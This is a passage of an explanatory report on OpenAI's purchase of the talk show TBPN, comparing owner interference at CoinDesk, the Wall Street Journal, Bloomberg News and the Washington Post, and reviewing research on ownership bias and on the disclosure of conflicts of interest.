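Musk could therefore do the show a lot of harm. X controls which posts its users see, and if it showed TBPN's clips to fewer people, the hosts might notice only a gradual fall in their numbers. There is no public evidence that this has happened. In July Coogan said that the show was growing and "all the metrics are good", although he had every reason to say so and gave no figures for X alone. He also said that TBPN now has large audiences on other platforms, which would limit the harm. If its new advertisers sign up for a year at a time and don't pay by the view, as earlier ones did, a drop in reach wouldn't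 cost the show money straight away.

The dependence might also make the hosts gentler with Musk, regardless of what OpenAI wants. They do still cover him. In August they spent 17 minutes on a deal that could bring forward his enormous Tesla pay award, and a digest title that month said some SpaceX investors had been "rugged", slang for cheated. To find out whether X has limited the show's reach, someone would need its monthly views on X and YouTube from before and after April 2026. A fall on X alone would be suspicious, particularly if it began around the sale or the trial, but X often changes its recommendations, so someone would also have to check whether other technology shows had the same fall.

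## Other news outlets owned by companies they cover

OpenAI has answered doubts about TBPN partly by citing precedents. The company wrote in its newsletter, The Prompt, that the purchase "isn't new in form", a passage Soni and Lamba of Reuters quoted on the day of the sale. Its examples were ABC, CBS and NBC inside large conglomerates, MSNBC, which Microsoft co-created, and Bloomberg News, which belongs to the financial data company Bloomberg LP. Lehane made a similar argument to Gold and Stelter, citing Westinghouse Electric's past ownership of CBS.

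OpenAI's historical examples are accurate, and there are earlier ones. Gold and Stelter begin in 1926, when RCA created NBC partly to sell radios. Americans trusted network news for decades while industrial companies owned the networks, and Bloomberg's reporters have broken many important stories. These examples suggest that a corporate owner doesn't automatically ruin a news outlet.

But OpenAI chose its examples from the more respectable kinds of company-backed media. Michigan Public also mentions *General Electric Theater*, which Ronald Reagan presented in the 1950s, and the podcasts that JPMorganChase and the grocery chain Trader Joe's make today. Listeners don't expect the Trader Joe's podcast to recommend a competitor's products. Lehane told Gold and Stelter that TBPN is about explaining the ideas behind AI, "not scooping or breaking news", which puts it somewhere between the Trader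 Joe's podcast and Bloomberg News.

The failure of Future, a website of optimistic articles about technology, gives some support to Lehane's argument that independence makes a show more effective. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz launched the site in 2021, and it closed in less than a year and a half. Futrelle, in *The AI Sector's Crass Bid for Media Domination*, quotes a Bloomberg journalist who called it a "snooze fest". But TBPN was also friendly to the industry, and viewers liked it, so Future may have failed because it was dull.

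Daring Fireball answered OpenAI's promise with two less flattering examples, The Washington Post under Jeff Bezos and CBS News under David Ellison. Both sides could add more examples, but comparing what an owner promised with what happened when somebody tested the promise is more useful. Four outlets have a record detailed enough for that: CoinDesk, The Wall Street Journal, Bloomberg News and the Post.

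### CoinDesk and the story that hurt its owner

CoinDesk, a cryptocurrency news site, resembles TBPN more closely than any television network does. It covers a single industry, and both of its owners since 2016 make their money in that industry. The first, Digital Currency Group (DCG), a holding company run by Barry Silbert, paid between $500,000 and $600,000 for the site, according to *How CoinDesk’s FTX scoop left a hole in its corporate overlord* (Lopatto, 2022).

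CoinDesk's safeguard was a written policy on editorial independence that it had agreed to with its owner, DCG. CoinDesk described the policy on its ethics page, along with guidelines on when an article should disclose DCG's ownership. OpenAI and TBPN have published nothing comparable.

On 2 November 2022, *Divisions in Sam Bankman-Fried’s Crypto Empire Blur on His Trading Titan Alameda’s Balance Sheet* (Allison, 2022) reported that Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, held $14.6 billion of assets. Much of that was a token issued by his crypto exchange, FTX. Four days later the head of Binance, a rival exchange, announced that the exchange would sell its holding of the token. FTX's customers rushed to withdraw billions of dollars that FTX couldn't pay, and it went bankrupt.

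The collapse then hit CoinDesk's sister company Genesis, a lender that DCG also owned. Genesis had $175 million stuck in FTX, and Semafor's *Online news site CoinDesk attracts suitors amid crypto crash* (2022) reported that Genesis halted customer withdrawals and stopped making loans. DCG itself owed Genesis $575 million. Genesis was already in trouble because it had lent heavily to a hedge fund that failed that summer, and CoinDesk's article made its position worse.

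Lopatto took the episode as proof of CoinDesk's independence, asking why else journalists would ruin their own struggling sister company. The article is a little weaker as evidence than that. Tracy Wang, a deputy managing editor, told Lopatto that "we didn't know it would lead to all this". DCG presumably didn't know either, so it had no reason to block a story about somebody else's trading firm.

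The months afterwards were a harder test, because by then DCG itself was in the news. US regulators charged Genesis in January 2023, and Roush's *What’s forced CoinDesk to cover its parent company* (2023) quotes a New York Times article on the complications CoinDesk faced in covering its parent. CJR's *The Lessons of Crypto Media* (2025) judged the site's reporting on DCG courageous and sometimes unflattering to the company. When Lopatto asked Michael Casey, CoinDesk's chief content officer, which stories about DCG he wished the site had, he paused and said the question was "a little too close to the bone".

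Some of CoinDesk's journalists also had money at stake. Since early 2022 the site had offered them rights that paid out if DCG's shares rose, partly to stop crypto companies from poaching them. They covered the crisis even though doing so may have reduced their own pay. If Coogan and Hays hold OpenAI shares, they won't necessarily protect the share price.

CoinDesk's record under DCG had a blemish, though. In August 2023 it withdrew two anonymous opinion pieces on successive days, each about a company that sponsored it, according to Castor and Gerard (2023). One of them asked whether Justin Sun, the founder of the crypto company Tron, would be the next Bankman-Fried. Kevin Reynolds, the editor-in-chief, said the piece had not met CoinDesk's standards. Castor and Gerard, who are fierce critics of the crypto business, didn't believe him. Reynolds may have been right, since an anonymous attack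 on a named businessman is hard to defend, but a sponsor would also have wanted the piece withdrawn.

### The banana article

CoinDesk's reporting helped cause a crash that left DCG short of money, and DCG put the site up for sale. An offer of $300 million had seemed too low in late 2022, but a year later Bullish, a crypto exchange, bought the site for about $75 million. DCG had mostly left the journalists alone, but its restraint didn't protect them after the sale. TBPN could face the same problem if OpenAI sold the show, because nobody outside the deal knows whether the promise of independence would bind a new owner.

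Bullish publicly promised at least as much as OpenAI later did. Bullish (2023) announced that CoinDesk would operate as an independent subsidiary under its existing management, and expressed "unwavering support" for its journalistic independence. CoinDesk also appointed Matt Murray, a former editor-in-chief of The Wall Street Journal, to chair an editorial committee that would protect that independence.

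The arrangements changed quickly. By February 2024, Bullish was explaining a restructuring to CoinDesk's staff, and Sara Stratoberdha, who became the site's chief executive, was answering their questions. One employee told Fortune (2024) that keeping Reynolds as editor was a good sign. The committee never gained a second member, and in June Murray, CoinDesk's only outside guardian, also became executive editor of The Washington Post, one of the largest newsrooms in the country.

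In late November 2024, CoinDesk reporter Callan Quinn watched Justin Sun eat a banana that he had bought as a work of art for $6.2 million. Her wry article about it mentioned the fraud charges he was contesting, and Sun's team complained about the tone. Schwartz (2024) reported in *Billionaire Justin Sun allegedly pushed CoinDesk’s new owners to remove banana article* that Tron, which Sun founded, was a major sponsor of CoinDesk's conference, and that Bullish, CoinDesk's owner, ordered the editors to take the article down. They removed it without the usual retraction notice.

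The journalists objected at a meeting with Bullish's chief executive, Tom Farley, and asked him to restore the article with an editor's note, but he didn't. Murray resigned from the committee on 16 December. Four days later Bullish dismissed Reynolds and his two deputies, Nick Baker and Marc Hochstein, according to *CoinDesk ownership Bullish fires top editorial staff amid newsroom controversy* (Schwartz, 2024). Baker had edited the Alameda story, and Hochstein was in charge of the site's ethics and standards.

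Stratoberdha told staff that the dismissals were part of a restructuring to cut costs and had nothing to do with the article. The timing makes that hard to believe, but it's not impossible, since CoinDesk's revenue had been weak and it had already laid off staff once. The removal of the article is much better established than the motive for the dismissals. Quinn also resigned. Members of the editorial team wrote in a letter to Farley that CoinDesk no longer functioned as an "independent subsidiary" and that Bullish had fully absorbed it; *Upset CoinDesk staffers send letter to owner* (Roush, 2024) quotes the letter from a report in The Block.

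Bullish was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Days before the dismissals, it had emailed employees, including CoinDesk's journalists, about the plan and told them to keep it confidential. The journalists knew something newsworthy about a company they covered and had instructions not to report it. TBPN's hosts are in much the same position with OpenAI.

Bullish's promise appeared to hold for about a year. OpenAI has owned TBPN for eight months. At the same point under Bullish, in July 2024, CoinDesk's award-winning newsroom still had the same editor and an eminent outsider to protect it.

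### A committee to protect The Wall Street Journal's editors

The Wall Street Journal, Murray's old newspaper, had an earlier and much stronger committee than his. When Rupert Murdoch's News Corp agreed in 2007 to buy Dow Jones, the paper's publisher, for about $5 billion, members of the family that controlled Dow Jones feared for the paper's independence. News Corp accepted a committee of five outsiders and needed its approval to appoint or dismiss the Journal's most senior editors. The arrangement covered who can dismiss the people in charge and who judges a dispute, two of the points on which OpenAI has published nothing.

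The committee was tested within months, when Marcus Brauchli, the managing editor, who ran the Journal's news coverage, resigned in April 2008 after less than a year in the job. He told staff that the new owners should have an editor of their choosing. The committee found out only after he had agreed to go, and complained publicly that News Corp should have told it earlier. But Brauchli had resigned with a financial settlement and did not accuse Murdoch of meddling in the coverage, so the committee had no dismissal to block. It then approved Murdoch's choice of successor, Robert Thomson.

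An owner with enough money can therefore easily get around a veto over dismissals by paying people to leave. Suppose OpenAI's contract with TBPN bars it from firing a host over anything said on air. After a bad month, OpenAI could still offer a host a generous sum to leave and start something new. If he accepted, OpenAI would have kept its promise, he would speak well of everyone involved, and his replacement would know how he came to leave.

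Murdoch had a stronger reason to interfere in 2015, but by the best available account he didn't. John Carreyrou, a Journal reporter, was investigating Theranos, a blood-testing company in which Murdoch had invested $125 million. In his 2018 book *Bad Blood*, Carreyrou writes that the company's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, raised the story with Murdoch, who replied that he trusted the paper's editors to handle it fairly. The Journal published it, Theranos collapsed, and Murdoch lost almost all of his investment. The committee was not involved. Murdoch may simply have thought that stopping the story would do him more harm than losing the investment, which is roughly the calculation Lehane says OpenAI has made about TBPN.

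### Bloomberg News and its owner's campaign

OpenAI cites Bloomberg News as a precedent, but Bloomberg's editor has been frank about how having an owner in the news can limit its reporting. In November 2019 Michael Bloomberg, who founded Bloomberg LP and owns most of it, announced that he was running for the Democratic nomination for president. John Micklethwait, the editor-in-chief, told the newsroom in a memo the same day that Bloomberg News would cover the campaign but would continue its practice of not investigating its owner, his family or his foundation. To be even-handed, it would not investigate the other Democratic candidates either.

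The rule had two exceptions. Reporters could continue to investigate Donald Trump's administration, because it was the government of the day. If other credible news organizations investigated any of the Democrats, Bloomberg News would publish or summarize their work.

Micklethwait's rule made it harder for the newsroom to favour its owner over his Democratic opponents, but it did so by limiting what reporters could tell readers about all of them. It also treated Trump differently from the Democratic candidates, and his campaign responded by refusing Bloomberg News reporters credentials for its events. The rule was short-lived because Michael Bloomberg left the race in March 2020.

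TBPN couldn't copy the main part of this rule, because its viewers come largely to hear about its owner and its owner's competitors. If the hosts stopped scrutinizing OpenAI and, out of fairness, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, they would have little left to criticize. Micklethwait could follow the rule because, as he acknowledged in the memo, Bloomberg News had built its reputation partly by not writing about itself and seldom writing about its direct competitors.

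The exception for other people's investigations suits the show better. The hosts already do something similar when they read out a newspaper's report on OpenAI or invite a reporter to explain one. One of those reporters was Mike Isaac. Gold and Stelter noted that when OpenAI bought the show, he wrote on X that he saw it as "a marketing expense". Inviting him was a small sign of confidence, because he had publicly belittled the sale.

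Micklethwait also told his newsroom what it would leave out, and the memo became public immediately, so readers could look elsewhere for that coverage. TBPN's hosts could also disclose what they leave out. If OpenAI's lawyers have asked them to avoid the company's finances before its share sale, briefly saying so on air would be more useful to viewers than a general assurance that the hosts are free to say what they want.

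### Jeff Bezos and the two halves of The Washington Post

When Jeff Bezos bought The Washington Post for $250 million in 2013, he was running Amazon, which the paper covers. The main safeguard was his written promise to employees that the paper's duty would be to its readers, not to its owner's private interests, and that he would not run it day to day. The Post's reporters also have professional standards and routinely disclose his ownership in stories about Amazon.

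The promise seems to have held for years in the Post's news coverage. In 2021 the Post reported that serious injuries were more common in Amazon's warehouses than in other companies', a direct test of that promise. Martin Baron, the executive editor until that year, has said repeatedly that Bezos never interfered with the news coverage. Baron got on well with Bezos and had his own reputation to protect, but few people were in a better position to know, and he had left the Post by the time he wrote a book about it.

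Bezos did intervene in the Washington Post's opinion pages. In October 2024 he blocked an endorsement of Kamala Harris that the paper's editorial writers had drafted, and more than 200,000 readers cancelled their subscriptions. In January 2025 the cartoonist Ann Telnaes resigned after the opinion editor, David Shipley, rejected her drawing of Bezos and other technology billionaires kneeling before Trump. Shipley said he had wanted to avoid repeating a subject that the paper's columnists had covered. Telnaes called the refusal "dangerous for a free press" (quoted in Post Alley's *OpenAI Buys a Media Company*, 2026). The next month Bezos announced that the opinion pages would defend personal liberties and free markets, and Shipley left.

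Post Alley says that Bezos expanded his editorial control, which is plainly true of the opinion pages. But American newspaper owners have traditionally had a say in their papers' endorsements, so he departed from his own earlier restraint more than from custom. He explained the endorsement decision in an article under his own name, arguing that endorsements make readers think a paper is biased.

TBPN does not separate news from opinion the way the Post separates its newsroom from its opinion pages. Coogan can read out a report about a data centre and immediately give his view of it. If OpenAI ever decided it was entitled to a say in the show's opinions, as Bezos did with the Post's, it would have a say in nearly everything on the show.

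### Why these cases came to light

The banana article became a scandal because CoinDesk published it before removing it. A copy stayed up on Yahoo News, the author knew the original was gone, and her colleagues were angry enough to talk to reporters. If an editor had looked at the list of conference sponsors in November and sent Quinn to cover something else, nobody would have heard about that decision.

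Restraint is even less newsworthy, because an owner who leaves a newsroom alone for ten years gives other journalists nothing to report. Murdoch's response to Holmes is known mainly because the reporter later wrote a book. The public record therefore overrepresents open interference at company-owned outlets and hardly includes quiet interference. Four famous cases aren't enough to estimate how often owners interfere, and researchers have tried to measure the average effect with much larger samples.

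The cases are better evidence of where interference starts. None of these owners is known to have suppressed a story about their own business, which is what critics of TBPN's sale mostly worry OpenAI will do. Bullish acted for a sponsor, Bezos intervened over an election, and Murdoch wanted his own editor. If OpenAI does interfere with TBPN, the first sign may be missing coverage of a large customer or a politician, which viewers who watch only for soft coverage of ChatGPT would not notice.

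### Comparing TBPN with the four outlets

All four outlets differ from TBPN in ways that affect how well a promise of editorial independence can work. The table compares whether they have a newsroom with its own professional rules, whether they earn their own money, and whether the person who oversees them also runs the owner's political or publicity work.

| Outlet | Newsroom with its own rules? | Own revenue? | Manager also runs the owner's politics or publicity? |
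|---|---|---|---|
| CoinDesk | Yes | Yes, from advertising and events | No, it had its own chief executive |
| The Wall Street Journal | Yes | Yes, from subscriptions and advertising | No |
| Bloomberg News | Yes | Partly, but Bloomberg LP's data terminals pay for most of it | No, though the owner himself ran for office |
| The Washington Post | Yes | Yes, but it has lost money in recent years | No |
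| TBPN | No | Some, from sponsors, but the amount is unknown | Yes, Chris Lehane |

CoinDesk's newsroom rules did not stop Bullish, but they are the reason anyone found out. CoinDesk's journalists knew that a site shouldn't delete an accurate article without telling readers, and had editors whose job was to say so. TBPN's hosts have never claimed to work that way. On the day of the sale, Coogan said people had been asking whether the show was journalism or commentary, according to TheWrap's *Why OpenAI Bought Tech Talk Show TBPN*. If someone at OpenAI asked a TBPN producer to take down a clip, the producer might see this as an ordinary favour to a colleague in another department.

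OpenAI can't easily replace Coogan and Hays, whereas Bullish could dismiss Reynolds, Baker and Hochstein and still run CoinDesk. A threat to resign would therefore carry far more weight coming from the hosts than from CoinDesk's editors. It would protect the show only if the hosts were willing to make it, and nobody knows what would lead them to do so.

CoinDesk was taking in about $50 million a year in 2022, ten times TBPN's advertising revenue in 2025, but a paying sponsor still got the article removed. Casey told CJR that the site's dependence on a small group of powerful companies in its own industry was "what condemned us".

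TBPN's sponsors create a similar risk. Several are large companies of the kind that OpenAI wants as customers for its coding tools. If the hosts mocked a sponsor's new product, and its chief executive complained to OpenAI while the two companies were negotiating a big contract, OpenAI would have a reason to pressure the show even though the segment wasn't about OpenAI. A little pressure might be enough, because the hosts also want to help OpenAI win such customers.

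The other outlets had their own publisher, editor-in-chief or chief executive, who could take a complaint from the owner and decide whether to pass it on. TBPN, by contrast, is under Lehane, OpenAI's political strategist. He told Gold and Stelter that the TBPN team would help as OpenAI builds "our own franchises and our own channels". He has always been open about seeing the show as part of a larger communications project.

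A separate manager isn't enough to protect editorial independence. CoinDesk had one, and Farley's order reached the editors anyway. But at CoinDesk the interference had to come from outside the newsroom, and the journalists noticed and resented it. Lehane could influence TBPN during an ordinary weekly meeting about budgets and campaigns without feeling that he had done anything improper.

### OpenAI's grants to newsrooms

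OpenAI also funds journalism that it doesn't own. By October 2026 it had given US newsrooms $25 million in cash over a few years, according to *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (Tofel, 2026). It paid some of this through its own fund and some through two charities, the American Journalism Project and the Lenfest Institute, and it also made several large one-off gifts. The cash alone is several times what Microsoft or Google has given. The lowest reported price for TBPN, a single show, is four times that $25 million.

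A newsroom that receives a grant keeps its own editors and usually has other income. If a local paper takes OpenAI's money and then publishes a damaging story about an OpenAI data centre, the company can refuse it another grant, but it can't replace the editor or ask the reporters to help with a product launch.

Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, is still wary of the grants. He thinks OpenAI regards them as marketing, expects the money to stop eventually, and warns that larger gifts make recipients more tempted to avoid criticizing the donor. He has occasionally advised both charities, so he is criticizing an arrangement that benefits his own clients. But he trusts editors to resist their funders, because he has often seen them do it.

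He advises recipients to tell readers when OpenAI has paid for a project, even through a charity, and to put a matching effort into holding AI companies to account. TBPN could easily disclose OpenAI's funding, but holding AI companies to account is harder for a show whose hosts spend some of their afternoons on OpenAI's marketing. A newsroom that regrets its grant can turn down the next one, while Coogan and Hays would have to leave their own show or persuade OpenAI to sell it back.

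## Statistical studies of owners' influence on coverage

Researchers have estimated owners' influence on coverage by comparing large numbers of reviews, articles and broadcasts from outlets whose owners have a stake in the subject with those from outlets whose owners have none. The results vary a lot. Film critics seem to treat films from their outlets' owners fairly, but newspapers covered a law worth billions of dollars to broadcasters differently depending on their owners' interests.

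### Film critics and their owners' studios

News Corp used to own both The Wall Street Journal and the film studio 20th Century Fox, so a favourable review in the Journal could help sell tickets to a Fox film. Time Warner likewise owned both Time magazine and Warner Bros. *Does Conflict of Interest Lead to Biased Coverage?* (DellaVigna and Hermle, 2017) looked for favouritism in both companies' reviews.

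News Corp's outlets rated Fox films more highly than other studios' films, but this could have been because their critics honestly preferred the kinds of films Fox makes, such as big adventure films. To account for taste, DellaVigna and Hermle used individual film ratings to match Fox's films with similar ones from other studios. After matching, the difference disappeared. They could rule out even a small bias, such as one extra star out of four for every 13 films. They also checked whether outlets were more likely to review their own studio's well-liked films, and found no systematic evidence of this.

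An earlier draft by DellaVigna and Alec Kennedy had found that critics were "mildly biased", according to the political science site Good Authority. The result evidently depends on which films the researchers compare. Anyone studying TBPN would have the same problem, because Coogan and Hays already liked ChatGPT's advertisements before OpenAI employed them.

DellaVigna and Hermle think that media outlets avoid favoring their owners' films because biased reviews would damage their reputations. The blog Overcoming Bias carried a simpler explanation, that good critics would quit if an owner made them praise its films, and would tell everyone why. This explanation fits Coogan and Hays better than it fits their producers. Film critics also don't market the films they review, so the result is only mildly reassuring about a show whose hosts work on OpenAI's campaigns.

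### The Telecommunications Act of 1996

Owners had far more at stake in the Telecommunications Act, which Congress passed in February 1996. Part of it loosened the limits on how many television stations a company could own. Gilens and Hertzman (2000), in *Corporate ownership and news bias*, compared coverage of that change in newspapers whose owners stood to gain from it and newspapers whose owners did not. They found substantial differences, with papers slanting their coverage away from what might have hurt their owners. Differences in the news can't explain this result, because all the papers were reporting on the same law.

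Another part of the law gave existing broadcasters free use of extra airwaves, which the US communications regulator valued at between $11 billion and $70 billion. Snider and Page (2003), in *Does Media Ownership Affect Media Stands?*, examined newspaper editorials about this gift. Their main result, as quoted in *Media Ownership and Democracy in the Digital Information Age*, was that among papers that took a position, all those whose owners earned little from television opposed the gift, and all those whose owners earned a lot from television supported it.

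The split was complete, but these were editorials, where American owners have always had a say. Snider and Page warned against generalizing, because media owners seldom stand to gain or lose so much money from one decision, but added that self-interest may be just as common elsewhere and only harder to detect.

A lack of coverage is harder to interpret than an editorial. Dean Alger, whose count appears in the same book, found that the evening news programmes of ABC, CBS and NBC spent 19.5 minutes on the whole law in nine months, mostly on side issues such as online indecency. All three networks stood to gain from the law. But Alger could not compare them with a network that had no stake in it, and producers may have thought telecommunications policy was dull.

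Snider argues that owners who want slanted coverage have every reason to get it in ways nobody can detect. One station owner, Nick Evans, did leave evidence. In January 1996 he wrote to Senator Bob Dole, a presidential candidate who opposed the gift, urging him to reconsider and mentioning that he owned ten television stations. Snider thinks Evans put this in writing only because he couldn't see Dole in person before the vote. Snider would therefore judge media owners by whether an arrangement looks improper, as ethics rules for legislators often do. TBPN's reporting line would fail that test, but so would any company-owned show, however honest its hosts. The test is therefore more useful for deciding what safeguards to demand than for deciding whether anyone has interfered.

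Snider also distinguishes an owner's interest in its own company from its interest in its whole industry. A rival network can point it out if ABC praises a film by its owner, Disney, but no network has a reason to complain about biased coverage of a law that benefits them all. TBPN could have both kinds of bias. Comparing it with other technology podcasts might reveal favouritism toward OpenAI, but not a shared reluctance to criticize AI, because many of those podcasters also make money from the industry.

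### Counting before and after a sale

Researchers can learn more when an outlet changes hands, because they can compare its coverage under each owner. The simplest method is to measure how much it covered each subject before and after the sale. The Benton Institute's *The Wall Street Journal Under Rupert Murdoch* does this for News Corp's 2007 purchase of the paper. Front-page coverage of business fell by about a third in three and a half years, while coverage of government rose. But those years included a presidential election and a change of government, so the Journal might have made the same changes under its old owners.

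A control group helps separate the owner's effect from the effect of the news. It consists of similar outlets that had the same events to cover but were not sold. This table gives invented counts of critical segments about OpenAI on two imaginary technology shows in the six months before and after OpenAI buys one of them.

| Invented example | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that OpenAI buys | 20 | 22 | +2 |
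| Show that stays independent | 24 | 34 | +10 |

After the sale, the first show aired 22 critical segments, two more than before. The independent show aired ten more than before, presumably because OpenAI had a bad six months. If the first show had reacted in the same way, it would have aired 30. Counting only the first show would miss this shortfall. Economists call the comparison difference-in-differences because it subtracts one change from the other (2 − 10 = −8).

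The method assumes that the two shows would have changed by the same amount without the sale, even if one was more critical than the other at the start. Nobody can check this assumption directly. If the independent show had hired an investigative reporter in the month of the sale, part of the gap would be due to the reporter. Such coincidences matter less when researchers compare many outlets in each group.

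A study of the Journal's front page found that its political coverage rose markedly over 27 months compared with that of The New York Times, which had the same election to report. The amount of politics on the Journal's opinion pages didn't change. The new owner is therefore a much more likely explanation than the election, though one newspaper is a small sample.

### Television stations that Sinclair bought

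Sinclair Broadcast Group owns many local television stations in the United States and has a reputation for conservative coverage. In September 2017 it bought 14 more stations from Bonten Media. Ten of them, in seven local markets, had their own newscasts. Researchers compared those newscasts with others in the same markets, before and after the sale. They took the transcripts from a national collection that covered 743 stations from June to December 2017, which they had divided into 7.4 million short segments.

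The stations Sinclair bought increased the share of time they gave to national politics by about three percentage points relative to their neighbours, which is about a quarter of the average share for all stations. The share given to local politics fell by about one and a half points. The stations' language about national politics also moved to the right by roughly one standard deviation, enough to move a typical station past about a third of all the others.

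Money explains at least part of this. Sinclair can show one report about Washington on all its stations, whereas a report about a town council is useful in only one place. Its new stations also spent more time on the scandals around Donald Trump, which a purely partisan owner probably would not have wanted. An owner can therefore change a programme a good deal just by making some material cheaper or easier to get. TBPN's producers can probably book an OpenAI product manager with one message to a colleague, while an engineer at Google may need permission from a press office. Over a year, that difference alone could lead the show to book more guests from OpenAI.

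Lehane's argument that OpenAI would gain most from an independent show assumes that viewers would notice a slanted one. Most viewers stayed with the stations that Sinclair bought, which lost around 600 households each out of a typical audience of about 25,000, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. The data covered only about three months after the sale, so more viewers may have left later. Stations that Sinclair had owned for longer had noticeably smaller audiences than their local competitors.

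Sinclair sends its stations segments that they must broadcast, and it often replaces their managers. OpenAI has promised not to control TBPN's programming, so the size of Sinclair's effect is a poor guide to what OpenAI will do. Later research on nearly all US local newscasts found that a takeover can make a station's coverage more local or less local, depending on the buyer.

Gentzkow and Shapiro, in *What Drives Media Slant?*, found little sign that owners influenced the political language of American daily newspapers. Readers' preferences explained about 20% of the differences between papers, and the owner's identity explained far less. This is consistent with the Sinclair result, because owners can have little influence on average and still have a great deal at a particular outlet. The finding supports the view that much of TBPN's tone reflects its audience of founders and investors,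 who like hearing good news about technology.

### News Corp's competitors in The Wall Street Journal

*Impact of Media Ownership on News Coverage* (Kedia and Kim, 2024) is the closest match for TBPN's treatment of Anthropic and Google, which compete with OpenAI. Kedia and Kim found that after News Corp bought The Wall Street Journal, the paper's tone toward News Corp's competitors became significantly more negative relative to similar reporting in The New York Times.

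The Journal's tone shifted even though a committee protected the paper's senior editors. The committee could hardly check the adjectives in thousands of business stories, and a promise of independence probably wouldn't prevent a similar shift at TBPN. But the hosts were already teasing Anthropic before the sale, so a researcher would need to measure whether they teased it more afterwards, and how any increase compared with other shows.

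News Corp's purchase also affected how far investors trusted the news. Luo, Manconi and Massa (2026), in *Political Affiliation and Media Distrust*, studied Dow Jones Newswires, an investor news service that News Corp acquired in the same deal. They found no evidence of a change in its tone, language or choice of stories about companies aligned with either party. Yet share prices began to respond less to its good news about Republican-aligned companies and its bad news about Democratic-aligned ones. Investors apparently expected the new owner to favour Republicans and discounted the news accordingly.

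Luo and colleagues studied political slant on a newswire, while Kedia and Kim studied a newspaper's coverage of commercial rivals, so both results can be right. The newswire example is more discouraging for Coogan and Hays because they could cover OpenAI exactly as they did before and still lose some credibility. Even a fair segment on a rival's failure would then be less convincing.

An owner's investors may also influence coverage. *The Role of the Media in Hedge Fund Activism* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied hedge funds that buy shares in a company and campaign to change how it is run. Dow Jones outlets wrote more negatively about a fund's target before the campaign began if the fund also held shares in the outlets' owner, News Corp. The effect was larger if the fund held more of News Corp, and smaller if the target advertised heavily in those outlets. OpenAI has many investors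 and TBPN has sponsors again, so a study of TBPN's coverage should include both groups, as well as OpenAI's direct rivals.

### Why the results differ

The film critics had less reason to be biased than the newspapers did, their readers could spot bias more easily, and their names were on the reviews. The table compares these conditions with two parts of TBPN's coverage.

| Coverage | Can the audience check it? | What could the owner gain? | Do the people making it have reputations to protect? |
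|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Easily, by seeing the film or reading other critics | Some ticket sales | Yes, critics sign their reviews |
| The 1996 law | With difficulty | Up to $70 billion for the industry from the airwaves alone | Less so for editorials, which are usually unsigned |
| Sinclair's newscasts | Only by comparing several stations | Lower costs and perhaps political influence | Presenters do, but managers choose much of the material |
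| TBPN on OpenAI's products | Fairly easily, by trying them | Sales to companies | Yes, but mainly for being knowledgeable and entertaining |
| TBPN on AI regulation | With difficulty | Possibly very large sums | The same |

The film result is a reasonable guide to TBPN's product reviews, because the hosts would look foolish if they praised a coding tool that half their audience had already tried and disliked. The studies of the 1996 law are a better guide to its coverage of proposed safety laws, although newspaper editorials are very different from a three-hour conversation between two hosts. Few viewers can judge whether a safety law would slow down research, a mistaken prediction might take years to come to light, and OpenAI has much more to gain.

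Personal ties complicate this comparison. Between 1997 and 2016, financial journalists who had worked or studied with a company's managers, or were connected to them on social media, markedly slanted their coverage of its takeovers. Coogan's long friendship with Altman is at least as close as many of those ties.

A study of TBPN would also have a sample of only one show. Even with a good control group, a researcher would struggle to separate OpenAI's influence from the effects of anything else that happened to the hosts in April 2026, such as their sudden wealth. Studying six or seven similar shows bought by AI companies would give a much firmer answer.

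### Experiments on disclosure

TBPN could tell viewers about OpenAI's ownership more often than it does, but disclosure doesn't always help. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested disclosure by having volunteers guess how much money was in a jar of coins after a brief look. Advisers who had seen the jar properly gave them a figure. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was high. In some cases, the guessers learned about this conflict of interest.

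The advisers exaggerated more when their incentives were disclosed, and the guessers didn't lower the figures enough to make up for it. For example, if an adviser adds $4 because of a disclosure and the guesser takes off only $2, the guess ends up $2 higher than it would have been without the disclosure.

Cain and colleagues suggested two reasons for the exaggeration. An adviser may raise the figure because he expects the listener to discount it, or he may feel that having warned the listener makes it acceptable to exaggerate. They examined both reasons in further experiments, described in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). The second seems the more likely risk at TBPN, because a host who has just joked about being on OpenAI's payroll may feel free to be as enthusiastic as he likes about the company's new model.

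The advisers in these experiments were strangers who would never need the guesser's trust again, whereas TBPN's hosts want the same people to keep coming back. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a similar experiment with coin jars in which advisers had reputations to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. TBPN has plenty of competitors, but viewers have to suspect a problem before they switch to another show, and a story the hosts left out is much harder to spot than bad advice about coins that clients could count afterwards.

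Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) reviewed the conflicting findings and argued that the experiments that found a benefit are often unrealistic. They wrote that disclosure works best when the experiment makes it obvious that the adviser is deliberately lying. Real conflicts of interest are seldom so obvious. Coogan probably believes what he says about OpenAI, and a viewer who finds him sincere may see no need to discount it.

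The lab volunteers trusted conflicted advice too much, while the investors in Luo and colleagues' study discounted a newswire's reporting even though it hadn't changed. People are evidently bad at judging how much a conflict of interest has affected what they hear. TBPN still has reason to disclose that OpenAI owns the show, because viewers who don't know this can't allow for it.

A last experiment by Cain and colleagues in 2011 found that putting biased advice directly beside unbiased advice did help. Coogan's habit of inviting an outside reporter to discuss OpenAI comes close to this. It would work best if the reporter came on straight after the hosts gave their view and was willing to tell them they were wrong.
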